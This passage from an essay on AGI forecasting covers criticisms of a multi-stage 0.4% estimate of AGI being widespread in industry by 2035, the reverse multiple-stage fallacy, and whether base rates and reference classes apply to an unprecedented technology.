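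Their critics also argued that progress in one area could make up for a shortfall in another, as when very efficient algorithms reduce the need for chips. One commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above its own average. All five are above average only about 3% of the time, whereas the sum is above average half the time. The commenter later conceded that the estimate of running costs allowed for very efficient AI, but still thought the whole argument required too many separate successes.

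Another commenter pointed out that the estimate included events that could derail progress but none that could speed it up, such as an international race, a breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, or an investment boom. If each of these had a 5% chance of putting the world on track, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would rise to about 3%. This seems to be the most damaging criticism because it doesn't require changing any of the original numbers.

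Adding routes can mislead as well. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* notes that someone who lists many ways something could happen, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, will get a total that is much too high. Ten routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but if the true figure for each is 2%, the total can't exceed 20%. The evidence that step-by-step estimates are usually too low is also thin. A defender of such estimates in the same discussion noted that Yudkowsky had based the fallacy on two examples, and that businesses successfully use these chains to predict how many visitors will become customers.

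The 0.4% estimate is therefore too fragile to use as evidence that AGI won't be common in industry by 2035. The two-stage calculation is safer because it has fewer judgments to get wrong, though a forecaster who is badly wrong about AGI's arrival will still get a bad answer.

### Does an unprecedented technology have a base rate?

Many people who expect AGI soon would reject the use of base rates altogether, because no earlier technology could do the work of its own inventors. Paul Christiano argued in the discussion of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' paper that automating research would radically shorten the time to AGI. If he is right, averages from a time when only people did research could be badly misleading. Even Sanders says that merely extrapolating base rates would be "a big blunder". Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that reference classes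 are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies.

The usual reply is that people nearly always think their case is special. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) found that, among 219 projects, those whose managers saw them as more unique tended to perform worse. *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025) reports that, among more than 1,300 projects, few if any really were unique. It advises managers who can't find a comparable project to break theirs into parts and look for precedents for each part.

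These studies concern projects that organizations planned and carried out, so they are weak evidence about an invention that might speed up invention itself. They do show that feeling that a project is unique is a poor reason to ignore the past. The advice to look at the parts is more useful here, because the past is a much better guide to one of the two parts, arrival and adoption, than to the other.

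The base rates for AGI's arrival are weak. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Good evidence about current systems should fairly easily outweigh a prior such as Davidson's 8%.

Adoption has many more precedents. AGI's ability to help install itself may justify forecasting a shorter lag than past technologies had, but a forecaster who assumes two or three years should be able to explain which of the usual delays will disappear, and how.
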